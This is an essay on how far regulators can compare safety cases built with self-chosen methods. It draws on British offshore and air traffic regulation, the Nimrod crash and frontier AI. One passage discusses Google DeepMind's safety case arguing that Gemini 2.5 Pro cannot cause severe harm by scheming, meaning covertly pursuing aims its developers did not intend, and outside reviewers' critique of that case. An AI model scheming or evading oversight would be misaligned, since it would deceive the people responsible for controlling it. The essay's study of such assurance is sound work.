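# Can regulators compare safety cases when every developer chooses its own methods?

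## What a safety case is and what it would mean to compare two

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A reviewer checks it, and a board, a buyer or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before the authorities will approve them. The idea has since reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that safety cases now figure in leading developers' safety policies.

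Many of the regimes that require safety cases let the duty holder, the company legally responsible for the hazard and for the case, choose the methods. Each duty holder picks its own tests, way of estimating risk and line of argument, so a regulator who receives five safety cases may get five different kinds of claim. Whether that is a problem depends on what the regulator wants to do with the cases.

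### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A safety case for a rope swing at a summer camp can illustrate all four. The scope is one child at a time, up to 60 kilograms, in dry weather, for this summer. The objective is that no child suffers a serious injury from a broken rope, a broken branch or a bad landing. The argument is that the rope and branch can each hold several times the greatest load a swinging child can put on them, and that the drop is short and the ground soft. The evidence is the rope maker's rating, a trial with sandbags, a tree surgeon's report and a measurement of the drop. If the camp lets two children ride together, or leaves the swing up until a wet October, the same evidence no longer shows that the objective is met.

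Buhl and colleagues sketch the same parts for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. Their sample objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. Their sample argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, expert consultation on which capabilities should count as red lines, and reports from outsiders who attacked the system to find its weak points. This is only an illustration, and they expect real early cases to be vaguer. A developer might aim for "no unacceptable risk", or use a stand-in for risk such as a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. It is much harder to tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "unacceptable" than whether they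 are aiming at the same number.

A safety case, unlike a folder of test results, includes an argument for why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes how this changed the task for suppliers, who were used to "documenting how hard people have tried" and now had to show how the product behaves. An outsider may see only part of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the case, which is the whole argument and its evidence, from the report that summarises it.

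### Fixing the means or fixing the goal

Prescriptive regulation specifies the design, test or procedure a company must use, while goal-based regulation specifies the safety result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Penny and colleagues, who worked for Britain's civil aviation regulator and the consultancy Adelard, give the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule would require the landowner to put up a one-metre-high rail along the edge, and a goal-based rule would require the landowner to keep people from falling off.

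An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, and can compare two cliffs with rails in an afternoon. Under the goal-based rule, one landowner might plant a thick hedge, another might move the footpath inland, and a third might pay a warden. The inspector then has to judge whether each measure will keep people from falling, and needs an explanation from the landowner, called a safety case, to do so. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) explains that the rule-maker settles the content of a prescriptive rule in advance, while the company settles the content of a goal only when it interprets the goal and acts on it.

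These labels are looser than they sound. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* places both goal-based regulation and safety case regulation under "macro-means", a class of rules that order a company to do something about the hazard as a whole, such as analyse its risks or run a safety programme. On that reading, a safety case regime is partly prescriptive, because the company must analyse and justify but can choose how. Decker also finds that regulators rarely use either approach in its pure form. The practical question is therefore which parts of a safety case a regulator should fix and which it should leave open.

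### From self-assessment to licence

Companies publish several kinds of safety document, which vary considerably in rigour. The least rigorous is the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), in which a US developer of automated driving describes its approach to safety. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), guidance from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, suggests twelve safety elements for a VSSA to address. For each element, it encourages companies to state either that they considered it during development or that it does not apply. Companies do not have to publish a VSSA, and NHTSA neither sets a format nor approves published assessments. The agency's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index states that a listing is not a federal endorsement.

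A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. It commits the company in advance to certain steps, but it covers the whole organisation, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that showing a model has stayed within the framework would not amount to a safety case, because the developer would also have to defend the framework itself by explaining why a model below its thresholds is safe enough to release.

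In the strictest arrangement, an operator needs a regulator to accept its safety case. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator in British waters may not run an oil or gas production installation until the authorities have accepted its safety case, and must then follow the procedures in it.

The main difference along this scale is who can refuse to accept the document. This kind of rigour does not by itself make documents easier to compare. Twenty voluntary assessments on one fixed template might be easier to compare than two accepted safety cases for very different oil platforms.

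### Three things a regulator might mean by comparing

The least demanding kind of comparison is to judge every case against one bar. A licensing authority does this, and it never has to rank two companies. It must apply the same objective, the same idea of what harm is unacceptable and the same demand for confidence to every case, but the methods and systems can differ. Suppliers of air traffic software could rely on any of several industry standards, and the regulator wanted equal assurance whichever one they used, an aim Penny and colleagues called "parity of assurance". The draft British rules therefore graded the rigour of argument and evidence on a five-step scale, mainly according to how critical the software was to safety. But complex requirements, inexperienced contractors and novel designs also called for closer scrutiny, and the drafters could not find a procedure for weighing such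 factors that they thought fit to put in a regulation. For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues see no agreed bar yet, and think reviewers will need one to treat developers consistently.

Ranking developers takes a lot more. To say that one company's system is safer than another's, a reader needs both claims to cover the same harm, in the same setting, on the same measure, at the same level of confidence. Suppose one company puts the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per year and its rival puts it at three in a million. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the first company's true risk lies between 0.1 and 10 in a million and the second's between 0.3 and 30. These ranges overlap so much that the estimates are almost useless for ranking the two. Yet both risks are well below a limit of 100 in a million, so the same documents could justify licensing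 both companies without showing which is safer. Better statistics would not make the figures comparable if one company counted only its own workers while the other included passers-by. Habli and colleagues met a version of this problem when they looked for evidence that safety cases work. They found success stories from large projects, but the systems and the style of reporting varied so much that the stories were very hard to compare.

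A regulator may instead want to track one developer over time, which needs no agreement between companies. The developer has to keep its scope, measure and method the same, or report what changed and run the old method alongside the new one for a while. It also has to know which product each result belongs to, because otherwise a trend line may combine results from different systems. The draft air traffic rules called this "configuration consistency" and required all the evidence to come from a known version of the software.

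How often a safety case needs review depends on how fast the system changes. British offshore operators must review theirs every five years, or sooner if the authorities direct it. Every five years would be far too slow for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with explicit conditions and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

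Tracking has its own drawback, because better methods make new results hard to compare with old ones. A developer that adopts a harder test may look as if its product has become more dangerous. A regulator could forbid the change to keep the results comparable, but would then be relying on an increasingly outdated test.

### Auditable, comparable and safe

A claim is auditable if an outsider can trace it to its evidence and test it. It is comparable if it can be placed on the same scale as another company's claim. Neither property establishes whether the system is safe, because a system can be safe or dangerous regardless of how well it is documented.

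In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, built on a claim that outsiders could audit but not compare with claims in other safety cases. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both. It also released the tests. Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the case for three months, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could follow the argument step by step and challenge it. They disputed the premise that a model would need such stealth to cause severe harm, citing two accidents in which nobody hid anything: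 a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012.

The reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they wrote their own, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets that definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the Knight Capital loss does not. The strength of the reviewers' own objection therefore depends on a threshold that the developer left out. If a rival published an equally traceable case but set the threshold at 10,000 deaths, outsiders could audit both cases and still be unable to tell which model was safer.

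How thoroughly an auditor can assess a safety case depends largely on access to information. The reviewers had no hazard analysis from the company. They did not know whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Brundage and colleagues argue that proper auditing requires access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, with the lower levels relying more on what the company chooses to tell the auditor.

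Claims can also be comparable and wrong. Decker gives the example of a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour. Drivers recorded at 65 and 69 can be compared exactly, and both are within the limit. In thick fog both may be driving dangerously, but a fixed limit gives the police officer no reason to ask whether they are. Common accounting standards let investors compare companies' books, yet some of the studies Decker cites attribute the failures of Enron and WorldCom to accountants who complied creatively with detailed rules. Goal-based regimes can have a similar problem. NCC Group, a security consultancy, warns that "safe enough" tends to end up meaning whatever is easiest to measure.

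### Three views on how much to fix

There is little direct evidence on whether regulators do better by prescribing methods or by letting developers choose them. Habli and colleagues found hardly any systematic research on whether safety cases improve safety, and Decker found similarly few studies comparing goal-based with rule-based regulation. There are three competing views on the question.

Supporters of the free-choice view think the regulator should set the goal and judge whatever argument the company submits, because the company that designed a system knows best how to show that it is safe. Supporters of the prescriptive view think the regulator should set the tests and procedures itself, because nobody can compare or reliably check claims that rest on methods each company chose for itself. Supporters of the fixed-structure view think every company should answer the same questions in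 the same form, perhaps with a shared diagram language such as Goal Structuring Notation, but choose its own methods for answering them.

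## The case for letting each developer choose its methods

The free-choice view grew out of a complaint that Britain had too many safety rules. In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, the government asked a committee under Lord Robens to review the law on workplace safety. Robens and colleagues (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of supporting regulations, and concluded that there was "too much law". They thought the most important single cause of accidents was apathy. Few people see a serious accident at work, so few think about preventing one, and having so many rules encourages them to believe that the government has already done the thinking. More inspections could not make up for this apathy. According to Hansard's record of a House of Lords debate on the report, also titled *Safety and Health at Work*,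 the chief inspector of factories had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or one for every 310.

Many of the rules were also out of date. One set, from 1921, governed a lead-making process that nobody used any more, and others covered felt hats and cutting files by hand. New regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen, according to History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*.

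The committee's best evidence came from a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents, only 50 involved a clear breach of the regulations. The inspectors thought extra rules would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error. But a survey of accidents leaves out any that the rules prevented. The committee also reported that the yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, all under the old system. Its evidence is good support for the claim that more rules of the same kind would have added little, but much weaker support for the claim that the old rules had not worked.

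### Piper Alpha and the operator's own understanding

Robens was mostly concerned with everyday accidents. For major hazards, the argument owes more to the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. A minister later acknowledged that inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and that the government had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that compliance with detailed prescriptive regulations "was not sufficient to ensure safety" (quoted in Zotov, 2021, *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*). The first of his 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation.

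The safety case was meant to benefit the operator more than the regulator. Tony Barrell, who ran the offshore safety division that Britain set up after the inquiry, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that a safety case was not "even primarily" a means of surveillance, and that preparing one would help the operator understand and control the risks on its own platform. An operator therefore has to satisfy itself that the platform is safe before trying to satisfy anyone else.

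Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, used two disasters to illustrate the case for setting goals rather than prescribing methods. In 1862 a broken beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery and 204 miners suffocated, so Parliament required every seam to have two ways out. That rule works because every mine can have the same problem. In 1974 a badly designed modification at the Flixborough chemical plant failed and the plant exploded. Accidents like Flixborough come from several faults coinciding, and the same combination is unlikely to recur, so a rule written in response to one accident does little to prevent others. The law that followed required companies to find and control their own major hazards.

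Cullen still wanted some detailed rules, but he distinguished rules about how to identify hazards and assess risks from rules about which precautions to take. He objected mainly to the second kind. His view therefore gives only limited support for letting companies choose their own methods, because a regulator could leave the precautions open and still specify how companies must analyse risk. The offshore regime itself leaned towards one method. Barrell had to answer complaints that it overemphasised quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which estimates risk by combining the frequency and consequences of each accident scenario.

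The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases, considers requiring a company to write one to be prescription also. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that this is prescription only in a "narrow, academic sense", because the company still decides what to argue.

### Knowledge, novelty, responsibility and gaming

The simplest reason for free choice is that the company knows its own system best. Penny and colleagues thought the innovator was better placed than the regulator to ensure that a new design was safe. This assumes that the people who know the system write the safety case, which is not always true. When North Sea operators prepared their first assessments, the larger ones did the work themselves to gain the experience, but some small ones lacked the staff and hired contractors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*. Penny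 and colleagues described a similar problem among British defence suppliers. Some hired outside safety specialists who might not know the sector or how the product was made, and who had to justify a design after others had finished it. Such a consultant may know little more about the system than the regulator does.

Rules also tend to fit old designs better than new ones. Penny and colleagues warned that rules based on experience can create unnecessary dangers in an innovative industry, and can eventually stop a company from adopting the best current practice. Offshore regulators faced a mild version of this problem with temporary refuges, where workers shelter during an emergency until they can leave. Cullen had mainly analysed large fixed platforms like Piper Alpha, and a refuge that suited one of those might not suit a small installation that usually has nobody on board. Barrell's division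 let each operator decide what its installation needed and defend the choice. Decker reports that regulators who set goals and left the methods to companies had seen some innovation in how companies complied, which in some cases kept "best practice" up to date with the technology.

A third argument is that if a company follows every rule and an accident still happens, people will blame the rules and whoever wrote them, even though the law holds the company responsible. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) gives a US example. After the Texas City refinery disaster, the federal workplace safety agency proposed $87 million in further fines against the oil company BP, partly because existing relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP answered that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most refineries' existing valves did not meet it either. British law imposes a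 general duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Hopkins argues that BP's answer would not have helped under such a duty, because the court would have asked whether the company had done all it reasonably could.

In this example, though, the general duty closes the loophole, and a legislature could impose the same duty while still telling companies how to measure their risks. The separate benefit of free choice is that the company has to commit itself in writing. Cullen noted that an offshore operator that ignores the procedures in its own safety case can face prosecution, an arrangement he called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

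The last argument is that developers can game fixed tests. Suppose a regulator publishes a list of 200 dangerous requests that every AI model must refuse. A developer can train its model to refuse those 200 and pass, and the result will show little about how the model handles other dangerous requests. A developer who has to persuade a sceptical reviewer cannot prepare so narrowly. But a developer who chooses the test can choose one that its model already passes. Buhl and colleagues say gaming could count for or against safety cases, since rules leave loopholes and a subjective review can let a weak case through. A regulator worried about gaming might do better to keep its own tests secret, or change them often, than to let the developer choose.

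### Judging the case without repairing it

The draft air traffic rules that Penny and colleagues describe show how a regulator can set firm requirements and still let developers choose their methods. The overall goal was that software risks be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A supplier had to show that the software's safety requirements were the right ones, that the software satisfied them, that each could be traced through to the finished product, and that other functions did not interfere. It also had to show configuration consistency. The supplier could draw its evidence from tests, experience of the software in service, or analysis.

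Each claim needed direct evidence about the software and "backing" evidence that the direct evidence was sound. For a claim that a controller's display updates within two seconds, the direct evidence might be a set of timings, and the backing evidence might be a check on the timing equipment. Compliance with an industry standard could support a claim, but usually needed evidence about the product alongside it.

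Andrew Eaton, who co-wrote that paper, later told safety engineers in *Transferable Safety* (2013) that the regulator may approve a change only if the delivered safety case justifies it. The regulator can ask questions, and can reject a case that is illogical, incomplete or contradicted by the regulator's own information. But it must not add to the case or write a better one, and the company still bears the risk after approval.

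Eaton says the regulator is trying to find out whether the applicant understands what makes its system safe, and an inspector who fills a gap in the evidence loses the chance to find out. Leaving the gap to the applicant can look pedantic, especially when the regulator can see how to fix it. But suppose a supplier has tested its display with 50 aircraft on the screen, and the airspace can hold 200. An inspector could run the missing test and find that the display works, but the supplier would still not have realised that it needed to check.

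A regulator needs a lot of expertise to scrutinise safety cases well. Hopkins thinks a safety case regime will almost certainly fail without a competent regulator. He gives the example of a British air force Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case had missed the hazards that led to the crash, and the air force had approved the case itself, without an outside regulator. He also says that reviewers must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, and that governments will have to pay them far more than inspectors usually earn. Britain's offshore division planned to grow from about 100 staff in April 1991 to about 400 three years later.

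### Carrying the argument to frontier AI

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI made an early argument for using safety cases for frontier AI. They listed conditions under which safety cases work better than specific rules, and argued that most of them probably hold for AI. Experts cannot yet say which precise steps would make a model safe, so a detailed rule might lock in a practice that turns out to be inadequate or pointless. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and some of that knowledge is hard to share even when the law requires it. There are also few frontier developers, and they can afford the work. Buhl and colleagues were less sure that the risk is high enough to justify the cost, because experts disagree about how high it is.

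Flexibility matters because the argument for safety may have to change as models improve. A developer can defend a weak model by showing that it cannot cause a catastrophe. Once a model can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use this ability. A rule that prescribed only capability tests would be of little use for the stronger model.

They also accepted some disadvantages. Outsiders can read a short public rule more easily than a long, technical and partly confidential safety case. Enforcement depends more on the regulator's judgement, so it may be less consistent. A regulator that never has to write detailed rules may also build less expertise and come to rely on the companies it supervises.

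Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems. If so, the claim that developers know best is also weaker, because developers won't know enough to write a good safety case, just as regulators won't know enough to write a good rule. A reasonable reply is that the burden of proof is on the developer. A developer with no good argument can't release its model, whereas a regulator that relied on rules would have to write something and then approve anyone who complied.

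That answer works only if the regulator can refuse approval. Buhl and colleagues discuss one option that would require developers to submit safety cases but give the regulator no power to penalise them or restrict release. They see it as a way for regulators to gain experience, but on its own it would not stop a developer with a bad argument from releasing its model. The burden can also shift to reviewers, as it did when the outside reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case wrote the missing definition of "severe harm" themselves. A regulator following Eaton's principle would have asked Google DeepMind for a definition and withheld approval until it received one.

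### When variety helps

The remaining argument for free choice is that companies using the same method may all miss the same problems. Penny and colleagues applied this idea within a single safety case. For the more critical functions, the draft rules expected a second argument based on independent evidence. One reason was that testing stops being convincing for software that must run for more than about 100,000 hours, or 11 years, between failures. Another was that a long and rigorous argument has more places where a mistake could go unnoticed. The same reasoning seems to apply to a whole industry, because if five developers use five different methods, a flaw in one method will not mislead all five.

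Using different methods can make it less likely that every developer misses the same hazard. Suppose five developers' systems share a hazard, and each method has a 10% chance of missing it. If all five use the same method, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the hazard; otherwise they all find it. If they use five independent methods, the chance that they all miss it falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one misses it rises from 10% to 41%. The average number of developers who miss it is 0.5 in both cases.

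Using different methods does not by itself make the average system safer. It replaces a small chance that systems fail across the whole industry with a larger chance that at least one fails. That may be a good trade for oil platforms, where an accident mainly endangers the people on board. It is a bad trade if one AI model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

The result changes if someone reads all five cases and asks why one developer found a hazard that another did not. One discovery is then enough to warn everyone, so the hazard gets through only if all five methods miss it. Comparing the cases this way is easier than ranking the developers because it needs no common scale. The 1 in 100,000 figure is still too optimistic, because real methods are rarely independent. Decker notes that goal-based rules often lead to a "compliance industry" of outside consultants, and companies that hire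 the same consultant may miss the same hazards.

It is less clear who would do the comparing. Penny and colleagues wanted companies to exchange safety cases through industry clubs, but admitted that it might be hard to find cases that were not commercially confidential. A regulator is better placed because it receives everyone's cases, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that it could use them to keep up with best practice and to write rules for less advanced systems. Eaton is sceptical about copying arguments from one case to another, since an argument that holds in one setting may fail in the next. But warnings are easier to pass on, because a developer can look for a hazard that a rival found without borrowing the rival's reasoning.

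If nobody compares the methods, the variety argument fails, but most of the other arguments do not depend on comparison. A rule written for old designs will still fit a new one badly. A company that has to make its own case remains answerable for it, and the case still benefits from the company's knowledge if its own engineers write it and a competent reviewer challenges them. The argument about gaming is weaker without comparison. Developers would have no common test to train for, but a reviewer who saw only one case at a time could easily fail to notice that the developer had picked the most lenient test in the industry.

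## The case that self-chosen methods produce claims no one can compare

A developer can choose a lenient test without meaning to deceive anyone. People who set out to show that something is true tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it. This confirmation bias is central to the best-known criticism of safety cases, made by MIT professor Leveson. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) used the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. As *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objection, someone writing such an argument starts by presuming that the system is safe enough and then looks for support. Safety analysis should instead look for ways the system could fail.

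At the camp with the rope swing, for example, staff who have to show that the swing is safe will collect the rope maker's rating and run the sandbag trial. If they instead have to work out how the swing could hurt somebody, they might think of a child walking across its path or getting the rope round her neck. The rating and the trial would still be correct, but neither covers those injuries.

Leveson mainly objects that safety cases can be wrong, but her objection is also relevant to whether anyone can compare them. If each company selects the evidence that favours it, a regulator comparing two safety cases can't tell how much each company left out.

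Leveson's remedy is to prescribe the process. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, objected in a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. He argued that every regime relies on evidence from the developer, who can present it selectively. Good paperwork for a test may reveal little about the test's quality. Leveson (2014) replied that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select what to tell the regulator.

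If a rule requires ten named tests and a company reports nine, anyone can see that one is missing. If the company chose its own nine tests, there is no required list to check them against. But engineers who have to list every way a system can fail still have to think of the failures, and they can be complacent about that too.

According to Andrew Rae in the same discussion, Leveson also worries that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as their adversary. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating British oil and gas installations, accepts that confirmation bias matters. He says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes so strongly emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator.

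Other supporters of safety cases also take the criticism seriously. Habli and colleagues call it credible, although they reject the suggestion that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

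### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British air force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and met a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage. The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

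The safety case was the best opportunity to find these flaws. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes how three organisations missed that opportunity between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

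BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

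Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE had charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

They could have corrected some of the errors in the Nimrod safety case, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* now uses as an example of what to avoid. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in the compartment where the fire started. It described the hot-air pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, but the pipe supplied extra air conditioning throughout the flight. It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying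 hours, although by 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight.

The manual does not say whether that estimate was for each coupling or for each aircraft. An aircraft has many couplings, so the two readings differ greatly, and an outsider would need to know which was meant before comparing the estimate even with the Nimrod's own leak records.

BAE said in response to the review that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But whatever started the fire, the safety case was wrong about the fire system and the pipe.

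Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft playing a major role in writing them. The regulator and the armed services would stop outsourcing them to industry and draw them up themselves. This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with Eaton's principle that a regulator must not improve a case it has to judge.

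### How much of the failure came from free choice

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

Much of what went wrong, though, was bad work. An engineer who does not check whether a compartment has a fire suppression system can make the same mistake on a prescribed form. Rules already existed, but QinetiQ's sign-off broke regulations and the ministry's team did not follow its own safety plan. The ministry was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the full review, found that safety had "slipped off the top of the agenda". Wilkinson thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed model of a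 safety case.

Haddon-Cave does not share the critics' enthusiasm for prescription. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he warned that complying with long-winded regulations can give people "false comfort" and lead them to focus on the process instead of the problem. He also complained that military safety cases tended to follow the same mechanical format. The manual cites a similar warning from Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, who thinks organisations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because their writers may have stopped thinking about the particular system. A regulator that wants comparable cases has to accept some of this risk.

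The Nimrod case supports Leveson's point about bias. Everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew. A fixed format might also have helped. If BAE had been required to put the number of open and unclassified hazards on the first page, the ministry's team could hardly have missed that the work was unfinished. But that would not have guaranteed a correct assessment of hazard H73, which the team eventually assessed and got wrong.

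### The regulator's workload

Free choice also makes more work for the regulator, because an inspector has to learn a method before judging whether a company has used it well. Suppose it takes three months to learn a method and one month to judge a case. Five companies that share a method take eight months of an inspector's time, and five with different methods take twenty. If nobody changes method, the difference disappears in the second year, when either group takes five months. Free choice therefore adds the most work in a young field where methods keep changing, which is also where its supporters think it is most useful.

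Some practitioners see the same problem. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports on a June 2026 meeting of around 30 senior people from hazardous industries and their regulators. It notes that standardised approaches save regulators from learning a bespoke method before assessing a safety case. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and the nuclear sector is losing experienced people faster than it can replace them.

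The Forum also reports that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation when they assess it at different times. A common method might reduce these differences, but inspectors would still have to decide how much risk reduction is "reasonably practicable".

The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that safety cases go back to being documents for the duty holder's own use. Safety cases written for the people who run the plant would be shorter, but not necessarily easier to compare, because a company writing for its own engineers has little reason to organise its case the way a competitor does.

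Leveson doubts that the United States could staff a safety case regime. She thinks it would be hard to find regulators who can evaluate any argument a company might make, and unrealistic to expect the government to pay for enough of them. Kelly supports safety cases, but thinks they cannot work unless reviewers are as good at criticising arguments as companies are at writing them. He says people often overlook the need for reviewing skills.

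Leveson is also suspicious of some companies' motives. After her paper came out, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began calling her, and she concluded that some US companies saw safety cases as a way round the rigorous procedures they currently have to follow. Wilkinson replies that safety cases were neither cheap nor easy for offshore companies, and that Britain adopted them because of Cullen's inquiry. Both could be right, because challenges from a capable regulator make a safety case expensive to write, and without them it can be a cheap way to avoid other rules.

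### Choosing a flattering measure

A company can also mislead people with accurate figures if it chooses the measure. One ferry company might run 100-mile crossings and have one passenger death per 10 million journeys, while another runs two-mile crossings and has one per 50 million. The second company can truthfully say that its journeys are five times safer. But the first has one death per billion passenger-miles and the second has one per 100 million, so the first can say that it is ten times safer per mile.

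The more measures a company can choose from, the easier it is to find one that makes it look safer than average. Suppose a company of average safety can choose from five independent measures and has an even chance of beating the industry average on each. It will beat the average on at least one of them about 97% of the time. If every company publishes only its best result, almost all of them can claim to be safer than average. A regulator could prevent this by naming the measure before anyone collects the data, or by requiring companies to report all five.

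### When prescription works

The critics propose instead that the regulator prescribe the tests and fix the thresholds in advance, and that outsiders review each company's hazard analysis. Leveson points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson objects that the Navy is a single organisation with a few classes of similar boats. Offshore regulators deal with many companies, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment.

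Research by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese helps explain this disagreement. In 2002, Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead argued that performance-based rules, which set a result and leave the means open, depend on the regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor that result, as is possible with smoke from a chimney. In 2003, Coglianese and David Lazer thought that when results are hard to measure, regulators could prescribe technology if the companies were similar, but that if the companies varied a lot, it might be better to require each one to plan and manage its own risks. They called this second approach management-based regulation, and safety case regimes closely resemble it.

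By this reasoning, prescription suits the Navy's submarines and safety cases suit oil platforms. It also suggests that safety claims are hard to compare partly because catastrophes are rare. If each of 100 platforms has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, a regulator can expect one catastrophe per century, which is far too few to show which company is safer. If regulators prescribed the methods, less of the difference between companies' estimates would come from how they were made, though the data would still be missing.

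Fixed tests, however, can miss new hazards. If the Nimrod's fuel did overflow during refuelling, the valve that released it and the pipe that ignited it were both working as designed. Each could have passed a test against its specification, because the danger came from how close together they were.

A prescribed analysis might have done better than a prescribed test. Engineers could have examined each compartment of the aircraft for what might leak into it and what might ignite the leak. But a regulator can require that analysis only once somebody knows it is useful, and for a new kind of system, it may be that nobody knows yet. Wilkinson argues more generally that prescriptive rules imply that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is as hard to prove as the claim in a safety case.

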